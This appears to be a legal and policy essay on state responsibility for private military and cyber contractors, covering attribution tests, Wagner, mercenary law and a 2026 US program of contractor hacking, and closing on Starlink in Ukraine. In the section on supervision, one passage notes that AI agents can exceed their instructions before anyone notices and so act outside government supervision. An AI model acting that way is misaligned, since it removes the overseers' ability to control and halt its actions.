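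A UN criminal tribunal rejected that test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had taken part in the persecution of non-Serbs in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia had officially withdrawn its army that May, but it left many officers and weapons behind and kept paying the officers. The tribunal's appeals judges held that "overall control" of an organized armed group is enough. The state must do more than fund and equip the group, for example by helping to plan its operations, but it need not order any particular operation. For individuals and loosely organized groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval.

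The ICJ chose between the two tests in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's claim against Serbia, Yugoslavia's successor, over the massacre of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide. Serbia had given that army a great deal of money and military support, but the court found no proof that Serbia had ordered the killings or had effective control of the operation. It declined to use overall control as a test of state responsibility because a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the test stretched the link between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". The court accepted that overall control might still be a suitable test for whether a war is international.

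### A contractor, Wagner and a patriotic hacker

If a company disabled the cluster under the contracted arrangement, the attack would be easy to attribute to the United States, because an official's approval would amount to an instruction from the state. If the company's own code then spread to a hospital, the spread looks more like something incidental to the mission than a departure from it, although the United States could argue that the approval never covered hospitals.

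Blackwater's guards at Nisour Square are harder to classify. They were not formally part of the government. Their rules allowed only defensive force, and their team leader had ignored an order, so it would be difficult to show that the State Department instructed or controlled the shooting. Under article 5, disobedience would not matter, but a lawyer would have to show that American law had given the guards governmental authority and not just a job protecting people. CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib fit article 5 better, because questioning an army's prisoners is much closer to exercising public power.

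The commissioned arrangement probably fits article 5 best, since a letter of marque legally empowers its holder to use force for the state. If so, the United States would be responsible even for attacks that exceeded the letter's terms, as long as the company was acting under its commission. Congress could supervise such a company less closely than a contractor and still make the United States more responsible for its conduct.

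Wagner's status varied by country. In Ukraine, it fought for Russia alongside the regular army and depended on it for ammunition, so its conduct is fairly straightforward to attribute to Russia. In Mali, its conduct could be attributed to Russia or Mali. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, reports that Wagner took part in 298 violent events there between December 2021 and June 2023. Malian sources said its men joined most of the army's operations in the center of the country. Mali is plainly responsible for what its own soldiers did at Moura, and probably also for the conduct of foreign fighters who joined an operation under its army's direction.

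To hold Russia responsible for Moura under the effective control test, an accuser would have to show that Moscow directed or controlled that operation. President Putin's later statement that the state had fully funded Wagner does not show this, nor does it amount to adopting the killings under article 11. The statement is more useful under *Tadić*, but an accuser would still need evidence that Russian officials helped plan Wagner's campaign.

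The Africa Corps, as part of Russia's defense ministry, falls under article 4. Russia's best argument would be that it has lent the force to Mali. Under article 6, a state that borrows another state's organ answers for what the organ does on its behalf, but according to the commentary the organ must be under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. A force that still takes orders from Moscow would not qualify.

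Patriotic hackers attack foreign countries out of loyalty to their own. After Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in its capital in 2007, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites with traffic for weeks. A member of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, later said that he and some friends had taken part on their own initiative. If so, Russia was not responsible for their attacks under any of the tests. Even the *Tadić* test would not apply, because a few friends are not an organized armed group. Ukraine came closer to giving instructions in February 2022, when its digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army" and the group's organizers posted lists of Russian targets online. A volunteer who attacked a bank on an official list did what the government had asked, though nobody had ordered him to.

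### The advantage of keeping a distance

Under the effective control test, a government can benefit from supervising its private forces badly. Officials who approve each target, forbid attacks on hospitals and watch the operation as it happens acquire the control that makes their state responsible, while those who hand over money and weapons and ask no questions may not. In his dissent in the Bosnian case, Awn Al-Khasawneh, the ICJ's vice-president, similarly warned that the test lets states pursue criminal policies through surrogates without direct responsibility. A committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has also warned that states sometimes use private military companies to hide their part in a conflict and gain "plausible deniability".

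Secrecy increases this advantage. Serbia had given the criminal tribunal minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. The ICJ declined Bosnia's request to order Serbia to produce the full text, then found the evidence of Serbian control insufficient.

There are good reasons for a strict test, however. If general support were enough, a government that armed rebels fighting a dictator would be responsible for every murder they committed, including those it had tried to prevent. A loose test also makes it easier to blame the wrong government for an attack and retaliate against it.

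Defenders of the test can add that a state which escapes attribution still answers for its own conduct. The ICJ held the United States responsible for arming and training the contras, which broke the rules against using force and intervening in another country's affairs. It just did not treat the contras' murders as American acts. (The United States rejected the ruling, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.)

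A state also has a duty to prevent some private harm. The *Alabama* arbitration applied this duty to neutral countries in wartime. The ICJ stated it more generally in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain did not prove who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. The court said a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

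In the Bosnian case, the court applied a related duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention. Once a state knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk of genocide, it must do what it reasonably can to prevent it. How much it must do depends partly on its influence over the likely killers. A sponsor with close ties to an armed group must therefore do more than a state without them, even if it does not control the group's operations, so it loses some of the legal benefit of keeping its distance. The court found that Serbia had done nothing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, despite its influence over the men who carried it out.

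But Serbia paid no compensation, because Bosnia could not show that Serbian efforts would have stopped the killing. A state that fails to prevent an attack can face much lighter consequences than one that orders it. The difference is smaller where the state controls the territory. Uganda occupied the Congolese district of Ituri from 1999 to 2003 and failed to restrain armed groups there. When the ICJ assessed reparations in 2022, it required Uganda to prove that its failure had not caused a particular injury in Ituri. The total award of $325 million also covered harm done by Uganda's own troops elsewhere in Congo.

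Governments disagree about whether states have a general duty to prevent computer attacks from their territory. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that states must take reasonable steps against such harmful operations. In statements published in 2021, the United States and Britain said they had not found enough state practice to establish such a rule. If American officials learned that a company was about to attack the cluster on its own and did nothing, their government could therefore deny both that the attack was its act and that it had a duty to intervene. The denial would be weaker if the attack did physical damage, since a wrecked cooling plant is not very different from a mined ship. It would fail if someone could prove that officials had secretly asked for the attack.

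### Who counts as a mercenary?

People often call armed contractors mercenaries, but very few meet the legal definition. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, sets six conditions, and a person must meet all of them:

- someone has specially recruited the person to fight in an armed conflict;
- the person does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities;
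- the main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised pay substantially above what its own soldiers of similar rank and function receive;
- the person is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls;
- the person does not belong to the armed forces of a party; and
- no outside state has sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

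Article 47's definition of a mercenary excludes nationals of a party to the conflict and covers only people recruited to fight. Blackwater's American guards in Iraq were nationals of a party while the United States was fighting Iraq's government, and the company had hired them to guard people, not to fight. Wagner's Russians in Ukraine were also nationals of a party. Its Russians in Mali were foreigners, but article 47 applies only to international armed conflicts, and Mali's government was fighting insurgents. A state can also keep foreigners outside the definition by enlisting them in its army. The military historian Geoffrey Best joked about how easily a mercenary could escape the definition.

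The protocol denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, but it does not make being a mercenary a crime. A separate UN convention of 1989 requires its parties to punish mercenaries and those who recruit them, and it extends the definition to people hired to overthrow a government. It has fewer than 40 parties, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined. The engineers who disabled the cluster would not be mercenaries in peacetime, because there would be no armed conflict. In a war between the two countries, their American nationality would exclude them from the definition.

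### When a contractor may be attacked or prosecuted

Contractors in a war are usually civilians, so the enemy may not lawfully attack them. According to *The Montreux Document* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2009), they lose that protection if they join a state's armed forces or an organized unit under a command responsible to the state. Civilians also lose it "for such time as they directly participate in hostilities".

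The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three requirements for an act to count as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy property that the law protects from attack. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense. Cooking for soldiers doesn't count because it doesn't cause harm directly. A guard who defends an ammunition depot against enemy troops is participating directly, but one who protects a convoy from bandits isn't.

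The same requirements apply to computer operations, and under the guidance, interfering with military computer networks can qualify. If the two countries were at war, an engineer who shut down a cluster that the enemy's army relied on would be taking a direct part in hostilities, even from an office thousands of miles away. The enemy could lawfully attack him there, subject to the usual limits on harming bystanders. An engineer who wrecked the cluster during the war just to ruin a competitor would be committing a crime but not participating in the hostilities.

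Writing the code is harder to classify. Developing general hacking tools resembles making weapons in a factory, which is normally too remote from the harm to count as direct participation in hostilities. Many lawyers think tailoring an exploit to a particular target does count, though others disagree. Lawyers also disagree about how long a civilian who participates loses protection. In the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian who takes part occasionally regains protection between attacks, while someone with a continuous fighting role in an organized armed group does not. The US military rejects the idea that a person can repeatedly lose and regain protection. Under the US view, a company engineer who carries out an attack every week might be a lawful target even at home between attacks.

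The risk of prosecution may matter more to contractors. A soldier in an international war is immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so a captured pilot cannot be tried for bombing an arms depot. A civilian who does the same has no such immunity, and the enemy can try him for sabotage or computer crime even if he attacked a legitimate target and harmed no bystanders. Taking a direct part in hostilities is not itself a war crime, though a contractor who targets civilians commits one just as a soldier would.

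In peacetime, the engineers could not claim combatant immunity. The foreign government could charge them under its own criminal law and ask any country they visited to extradite them. Approval from Washington would help show that the United States was responsible, but would not reliably protect them in a foreign court.

### What a state may not contract out

International law expressly reserves very few tasks for officials. The Montreux Document, which 17 governments including those of the United States, Britain and China endorsed in 2008, restates the existing rules for private companies in war and recommends good practices, but creates no new obligations. Its ban on outsourcing covers only tasks that the laws of war explicitly assign to a state agent, such as serving as the officer responsible for a camp for prisoners of war or interned civilians. A company may still supply the camp's cooks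 and even its guards.

Combat is not on the list. The document only advises governments to consider, when deciding what to contract out, whether a service could lead the company's staff to participate directly in hostilities. The omission reflects the law, because states had never agreed to a general ban on private fighters, and diplomats restating the law could not add one.

More than 700 companies signed the industry's own code of conduct, but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to ICT4Peace's *Defining State Responsibility for PMSCs* (2024). In 2013 governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association to oversee the companies.

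The UN's experts on mercenaries proposed a much broader ban in the UN Human Rights Council's *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011). The draft would have forbidden states to outsource "inherently State functions" under any circumstances. These included direct participation in hostilities, taking prisoners, espionage, intelligence, interrogation, and police powers such as arrest. They also included passing on knowledge with military, security or policing uses, which would have ruled out most private training of soldiers.

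The draft was inconsistent about this. It defined the military services that companies could offer under license to include intelligence and the same transfer of military knowledge, so a training company could not have told from the text whether it needed a license or had to close. More importantly, the draft would have made each state responsible for the military and security activities of every such company registered or operating in its jurisdiction, whether or not the state had hired it. States could no longer have avoided responsibility by keeping their distance from a company, since nobody would have had to prove that they controlled it. But a government would also have been responsible for companies it had no practical way to supervise, which helps explain why the countries where most of these companies are based did not want the treaty.

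### The negotiations in 2026

States have been negotiating a different text since the Human Rights Council set up a new working group in 2017. They asked the group to draft a "regulatory framework" but left open whether it would be binding. A resolution of October 2023, the UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2023), extended the talks for three years on the same terms. Delegates discussed a revised fourth draft in April 2025, according to ICoCA (2025), the association that oversees the industry's code. By their seventh session, in April 2026, they had a revised fifth draft but still had not decided whether it would be a treaty.

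One disputed passage could affect private hacking. Mosidze explains that the fifth draft would require states to keep companies away from weapons that international law prohibits. The draft lists "cyber weapons" among them, but the list is in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on, and several delegations want to delete it. If the list survived in a binding treaty, a member state might have to forbid companies to carry out an attack like the one on the cluster, even under contract. But no general rule of international law prohibits cyber weapons, so a government could argue that the ban covers only those that are already illegal.

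Other critics think the draft is already out of date. Privacy International complains in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* that the draft neglects surveillance, which played little part in the industry's work when the talks began and is now one of its main services. Nowzari (2026) reports in *UN experts warn technology advances threaten accountability in mercenary activity* that the UN's mercenary experts warned in September about rapid advances in artificial intelligence. The working group's three-year term was due to end the following month, with no agreed text.

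## Can a government license private companies to hack abroad?

American law forbids a company to break into anyone else's computer, even if it belongs to a foreign gang that has just robbed the company. The government can try to get around that ban by hiring companies to hack as part of its own law enforcement work, and in August 2026 the White House ordered a program to do this. Bills in Congress would go further and revive letters of marque for hackers.

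### The ban and its exception

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands is a separate offense. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, according to Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues in *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The act also protects foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. That covers almost anything connected to the internet, very probably including the foreign training cluster.

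The provisions that prohibit hacking apparently also make it a crime for the victim of an attack to hack back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. A 2015 statute lets companies take defensive measures on their own networks, or on someone else's with permission, but it doesn't cover measures that destroy or substantially harm an outsider's system.

Section 1030(f) of the act makes an exception for "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. According to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026), no court has squarely decided whether this protects a private company working for such an agency. Judges have had little reason to consider the exception because American investigators who shut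 down criminal networks have usually had a court order, help from the foreign country concerned, or both.

Agencies can act only through people, so a contractor who types what an FBI agent tells him to type is fairly clearly taking part in an activity of the FBI. This is less clear when the company found the target, designed the operation and runs it with little contact with the agency. A company that wants the exception to apply therefore has reason to welcome close supervision. That supervision also makes the operation easier to attribute to the United States under international law.

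The exception covers only activity that is "lawfully authorized", and it doesn't supply that authority. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American cyberattacks have traditionally relied on the laws governing the military or the intelligence agencies. The FBI and one Homeland Security office have intelligence powers, but neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security has the military's powers. The new program can therefore do only what those departments could already lawfully do themselves, and how much destruction abroad that includes is far from settled.

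### Victims, privateers and contractors

The oldest proposal would let victims hack back. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given a company a defense against prosecution if it entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did next. The company had to notify the FBI first but didn't need its permission. It could not destroy other people's data on the machine, and an injured bystander could still sue. Neither version passed. The main weakness was that angry, hurried victims would choose their targets using evidence no official had checked.

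Other bills would license hackers as privateers. Representative David Schweikert proposed cyber letters of marque in August 2025, and his bill was still in committee a year later, according to Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy director, writing for Aspen Digital. On July 15, 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. *Congressman Burchett Introduces Bill to Allow to President to Issue Cyber Letters* (Office of Congressman Tim Burchett, 2026) describes "limited cyberspace operations", while Lee promised "digital privateers" who would raid America's enemies and split the profits with the government.

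*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) describes a bill that would let the president issue letters of marque to private parties, commissioning them to act against foreign people and entities responsible for cyberattacks on Americans or their property. Holders would have to post a bond, log everything they did and avoid knowingly targeting American citizens. The president could set aside up to 15 percent of the assets they recovered to fund their bounties. Nobody could sue a holder over conduct that the letter authorized. If Congress also approved letters of marque for land or sea, as another Lee bill proposes for use against drug cartels, the same company could operate there too.

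Lee's summary includes "foreign adversaries" among the targets, not just criminals. A company with a letter could therefore end up attacking a foreign intelligence service without an official approving that particular attack.

Under the third model, a supervised contractor may carry out only operations that the government has approved. The White House chose this model after months of suggesting that it had no such plan.

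### From denial to memorandum

In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* reported that a draft national cyber strategy would enlist companies in attacks on criminal and state-sponsored hackers. The final strategy of March 6, 2026 was vaguer, promising to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. An executive order issued the same day called for a new operational team at the National Coordination Center, a federal body that fights international crime, and directed it to involve companies "as appropriate", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases New National Cyber Strategy and Executive Order*.

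Later that month, officials denied that companies would carry out attacks. "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," Thomas Lind, a White House cyber adviser, told a conference in Prague, according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber 'letters of marque' speculation*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said companies would contribute technical skill and information about threats. Some industry executives still predicted in April that the government would eventually hire companies to support its operations, Defense One (2026) reported.

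The president signed the memorandum on August 12. Lind had said there would be no letters of marque and no hacking back, and that was still accurate, but companies would now conduct cyberattacks for the government.

### What the memorandum allows

The National Coordination Center runs the program, and its two directors must approve each operation in writing. Companies may carry out cyber effects operations as well as surveillance operations, in which they secretly enter a computer system to collect information, including information that could help a later attack.

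Companies can propose operations using tips from other businesses and may sign commercial agreements with them. The White House text does not specify who pays whom under these agreements. As written, it would apparently let a bank pay a hacking company to propose an operation against the gang that robbed the bank. The company would have to disclose the agreement to the center, and the directors could refuse the operation. But if they approved it, the bank would come close to hacking back through an intermediary.

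The memorandum's ban on targeting state groups covers only those that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that a government pays, protects and sometimes directs can therefore be a target, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* notes. CSIS's analysis overstates the ban when it describes the memorandum as forbidding operations against groups associated with a state.

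There is a reasonable case for this presumption, although one might expect the opposite in a program meant to avoid clashes with foreign governments. Many Russian ransomware gangs have some connection with the security services, and if any connection were enough to exclude them, Moscow could protect a gang just by showing a connection to it. The presumption also makes governments that use criminals as proxies face some of the consequences of their denials. Russia told American officers at Khasham that the attackers were not its own, so it could not easily object afterward that the United States had struck Russian forces. But a government that denies running a gang can still complain about foreigners breaking into computers on its territory.

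The memorandum bars the directors from approving operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force. Cooper and Chertoff note that it doesn't settle whether someone more senior could approve them. The directors could still approve an operation with a one-in-twenty chance of shutting down a hospital, because it would not be "likely" to kill anyone.

These limits would keep the program from targeting most foreign AI projects, but perhaps not all. The memorandum doesn't require crime to be a group's main business. A private laboratory that hacked an American company to steal its models would have committed cyber-enabled crime against a US person, and might qualify as a target. Destroying the laboratory's cooling equipment would probably be prohibited as a use of force, but temporarily locking its engineers out of their computers might be allowed.

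### The program by December 2026

The directors had until October 11 to write the operating procedures, which are supposed to cover vetting, target selection and coordination with the military and the intelligence agencies. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the administration was still staffing the program's leadership, which makes it doubtful that the procedures were finished on time. Officials had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them from lawsuits.

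National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the program's most prominent defender, argued in September that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). By November 19 he was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). His office is one of two White House recipients of the program's first status report, due in February 2027. As of early December, there were no public reports of a company carrying out an operation under the program.

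### Is this work that only officials may do?

The memorandum seems designed to satisfy the discretion test for inherently governmental functions, under which a contractor's choices may not bind the government without meaningful oversight. An official reviews every operation and can refuse it, so on paper the company decides nothing. But under the test, a rubber stamp does not count as meaningful oversight. The memorandum calls for standard templates for proposing targets and for automation to streamline the program. These are sensible ways to handle many operations, but they also make it easier to approve one without understanding it. An official who reviews forty operations a day cannot question the company's engineers about each one, as an official who reviews two a month could.

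The government also approves an operation before the company knows everything it will find. The company must stop and report if it strays outside the approved operation, and it must report if it comes to believe the operation may kill someone. Lynch objects that the contractor itself has to take all of these steps. "Approval is paperwork," he writes. "Supervision is capability." AI agents make supervision harder because they can go beyond their instructions before anyone notices. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that does so is by definition acting outside government supervision.

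The memorandum requires the government to keep "operational control". The procedures could make that concrete, for example by requiring a qualified official to watch each effects operation and be able to halt it. Such a rule would give the program a good claim to pass the discretion test. Otherwise, the program would depend on the company to notice its own mistakes.

Written approval does not satisfy the other test, which reserves any exercise of sovereign power for federal employees, however little discretion it involves. If a contractor may not serve an arrest warrant, it should not be allowed to destroy a foreigner's server just because two officials signed the order.

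The program's legal theory makes this problem worse. The exception in the hacking statute covers only the government's law enforcement or intelligence activity, so the memorandum provides that companies act "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its legal powers. The more convincing that description is, the more the company appears to be exercising sovereign power.

Police often use private help that involves no sovereign power, such as a locksmith who opens a suspect's door for officers with a warrant. A defender could cite this practice, but those officers conduct the search themselves, whereas under this program the company goes in. The defense is stronger for surveillance than for destruction, because the statutory definition normally excludes information gathering. But Congress probably wasn't thinking of secret break-ins when it wrote that exclusion, and they look much like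 executing a search warrant. Under the current wording, the effects operations are more likely than not to fail the test, and the surveillance operations are a closer call.

The answer may depend in practice on which department hires the companies, because the Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22 reserves destructive cyber operations for military personnel but doesn't bind the Justice Department or Homeland Security. There was a legal reason to put the program in law enforcement agencies, because the hacking statute's exception names them. But that choice also avoided the Pentagon instruction, the one federal rule that plainly bars contractors from this work.

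Olsen and colleagues report that agencies had until then interpreted the inherently governmental rule cautiously and had sharply limited what contractors could do in operations that might harm third parties. They expected the March strategy to encourage government lawyers to reconsider. Lynch wants Congress to put offensive cyber operations on the list of work reserved for federal employees. Contractors could still build tools and give advice, as they do now.

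### More hackers, but not faster decisions

American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. Private companies have much of the skill needed to disrupt the criminals. Microsoft has a unit that uses the courts to take over criminals' infrastructure, and Google recently set up a unit to disrupt threats. Analysts at CSIS think companies could give the government the speed and scale it needs, especially against ransomware gangs and the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. They also like the memorandum's openness to small firms, which have struggled to sell to the government.

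*Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, a 2022 student note by La Rue, who was also a Defense Department contracting officer, made a similar case for the military. La Rue observed that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, used contractors only in the early phases of an operation, before launch. He proposed using them in every phase because the command had taken on a more aggressive strategy without a force designed for it. He argued that this required no new legal authority and offered better command and control than other ways of using companies against foreign hackers.

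La Rue attached two limits to the proposal. Contractors should take part only in operations below the threshold of a use of force, because private fighters in a serious conflict are harder to control and can escalate it. The arrangement should also be temporary. Companies and the military compete for the same people, so a larger private market could make it harder for Cyber Command to recruit and keep them. The August program has something like the first limit but no end date. If the program succeeds, the Justice Department could become dependent on companies that have hired away the people it would need to do the work itself.

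A shortage of hackers may not be the main cause of delay, either. The CSIS paper, which supports the program, acknowledges that telling criminals from state agents could take months of intelligence work, and that the chance to act may pass in the meantime. Hiring companies would not speed up that work, which the government would still have to do or check. The presumption that a group is not part of a state does speed things up, by letting officials proceed without knowing whether it is.

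### Wrong targets and angry ones

Hackers routinely work through other people's computers, so an attack on the apparent source of a crime may hit an innocent company. A privateer captain could stop a ship and read its papers, but "malware doesn't fly a flag of origin," as Lynch wrote in an earlier essay for Aspen Digital. Lynch also warned in the essay that a counterattack could spread to hospitals, banks or utilities.

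Government hackers face the same uncertainty, however, so this is mostly an objection to hacking itself. It applies especially to contractors only if they have a reason to be less careful. A company paid per operation would want to propose many of them, and would lose money by admitting that a target was doubtful. A salary or a fixed daily rate would avoid that problem, so the unresolved question of how to pay contractors is important.

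Retaliation is a risk more specific to companies. The administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organizations, and companies have told policymakers that they fear for their staff if they take on such groups. The CSIS paper recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI plan for protecting those employees. Foreign governments may also retaliate, and Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that escalation would probably cost American companies money whether or not they had joined the program. Its example is scam centers in Southeast Asia, where US officials have accused several politicians of profiting from and protecting the business. An attack on a politician's source of income could provoke his government even if the criminals don't work for it.

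Lynch and La Rue worry that the United States would encourage other countries to use private hackers. Russia, China and Iran already do, so the effect on them may be small. It could be larger on countries that have held back, and American diplomats would find it awkward to object. If the program works as written, they could still point out that the US government approves each operation and is responsible for it, while the Russian government disowns its patriotic hackers.

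Companies may worry most about being sued or prosecuted. After *Hencely v. Fluor*, a contractor can't expect protection for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorized, and Olsen and colleagues advise companies to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation. State hacking laws still apply, as do the laws of the country where the target's computers are. Federal agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation for a contractor's losses, because that could commit money Congress hasn't approved. They can cover "unusually hazardous" risks, such as those of nuclear work, but the rules don't define the term, and it is unclear whether hacking qualifies.

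A CSIS paper suggests that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then review it. That would attract companies, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to stay within their instructions while the procedures were still untested. Protecting only conduct that an official had approved in writing would reassure careful companies without helping reckless ones.

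### A bond without a prize court

Lynch sees the $1 million bond as proof that the program is privateering under another name. "Governments command their agents," he writes. "They bond their licensees." An ordinary contractor's performance bond guarantees that the government gets what it paid for, but this bond punishes misconduct in the use of delegated force, as the bonds of 1776 and 1812 did.

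The bond is weaker evidence than Lynch suggests. A privateer captain chose which ships to attack and kept a share of what he took, while these companies need approval for each target and are not promised a share. A government could sensibly demand a bond even from a contractor it supervised closely. Lynch is more convincing when he argues that signing an order does not ensure control over what follows, a problem that would exist even without a bond.

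The new bond may be a weaker deterrent than the 1812 bond, which was large compared with the cost of fitting out a privateer. The departments may choose not to require the new one. They could also set it above $1 million, and would need to for it to matter to a large defense contractor. The 1812 bond also covered compensation for unlawful damage, whereas a company forfeits the new one for breaking its contract, with no provision for paying any of the money to victims.

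The biggest difference is that the August program has nothing like a prize court, where the owner of a wrongly seized ship could recover it and sometimes win damages. Instead, it checks operations beforehand, which suits attacks that nobody can undo. But a hosting company in Brazil that lost its servers by mistake would have no special tribunal to go to, and the memorandum expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Lee and Burchett bill would leave such a company worse off, because it would drop the approval of each operation and bar suits over anything the letter authorized.

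The program could come to resemble privateering more closely if it starts taking property. A CSIS paper suggests seizing criminals' cryptocurrency as a sensible first pilot because the risks are relatively low. If the companies received a share of what they seized, they would be capturing foreign property for profit on the government's authority. Even lawyers who favor a narrow reading of the Constitution's marque clause accept that it covers commissions to capture property, so the president would then find it much harder to explain why the program didn't need a vote in Congress.

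## What wartime decisions did technology firms make in Ukraine?

A company can gain power over a war without a license or contract to use force. If an army relies on a service that only one company can provide, that company can change what the army can do by changing the service. Because nobody has delegated coercive power to the company, most of the limits on hiring or licensing private force do not apply.

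Ukraine began using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Russian hackers had disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's military used. Soldiers could carry a Starlink terminal to the front, and they soon used it to talk, correct artillery fire and fly drones. SpaceX can refuse service to one terminal, to every terminal in an area, or to any terminal moving above a set speed. Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately" if SpaceX turned Starlink off (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). He added that this was not a threat.

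### The Crimean coast, 2022

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. The operators steered them over Starlink and lost the connection near the coast. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, initially wrote that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" there during the attack (quoted in Snopes, 2023).

Isaacson withdrew that version a year later, as the book came out. *The Washington Post*, which had printed an extract, ran a correction. According to the correction, as quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometers of the coast, and when the Ukrainians discovered this and asked him to activate it, he refused. Isaacson explained that he had mistakenly thought Musk made the policy that night. "He now says that the policy had been implemented earlier," Isaacson wrote of Musk in a post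 quoted by KTVZ. The corrected account is probably right, but it depends heavily on what Musk told Isaacson afterward.

Musk gave two reasons for refusing. The first was his own judgment about the war. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). At a conference that September, he gave the second reason, that American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval. He said he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch it on. If the sanctions had been his only reason, he could have referred the request to officials in Washington. The attack failed, but Ukrainian sea drones struck the fleet's main port the following month, so the refusal delayed such attacks without preventing them.

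### Kherson, 2022

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious decision, also made in September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report, this disrupted drones and artillery and upset a plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav.

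SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The report relied on three anonymous sources, but they described a specific order to a specific office. A few months before the report, Musk had promised that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with the country's policy.

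If they were right, Musk went further at Kherson than he had off Crimea, because he cut off a service that soldiers were using during an operation. His only authority for this was SpaceX's ownership of the network. The Pentagon did not yet have a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, and none of the accounts mentions an order from any government. Ukraine still recaptured Kherson that November, but nobody knows how many Russian soldiers escaped because the encirclement failed.

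### The Pentagon's contract

SpaceX at first gave away much of the Starlink service, but in autumn 2022 it asked the Pentagon to take over the cost. It also tried to limit military uses. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it.

That June the Pentagon announced that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. SpaceX also created Starshield, a version for governments. This was partly because of worries in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink, according to a congressional aide in the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). Starshield was meant to let a government, rather than a company executive, decide how its military used the service. But the Starshield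 service in Ukraine runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites, so the government had bought a right to the service but not the network itself.

### Keeping Russia off the network

Russian troops, too, were using Starlink for communications by the end of 2023, and in December 2025 they began guiding attack drones with it on a large scale, according to Khimich (2026) in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*. On January 26, 2026, one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours.

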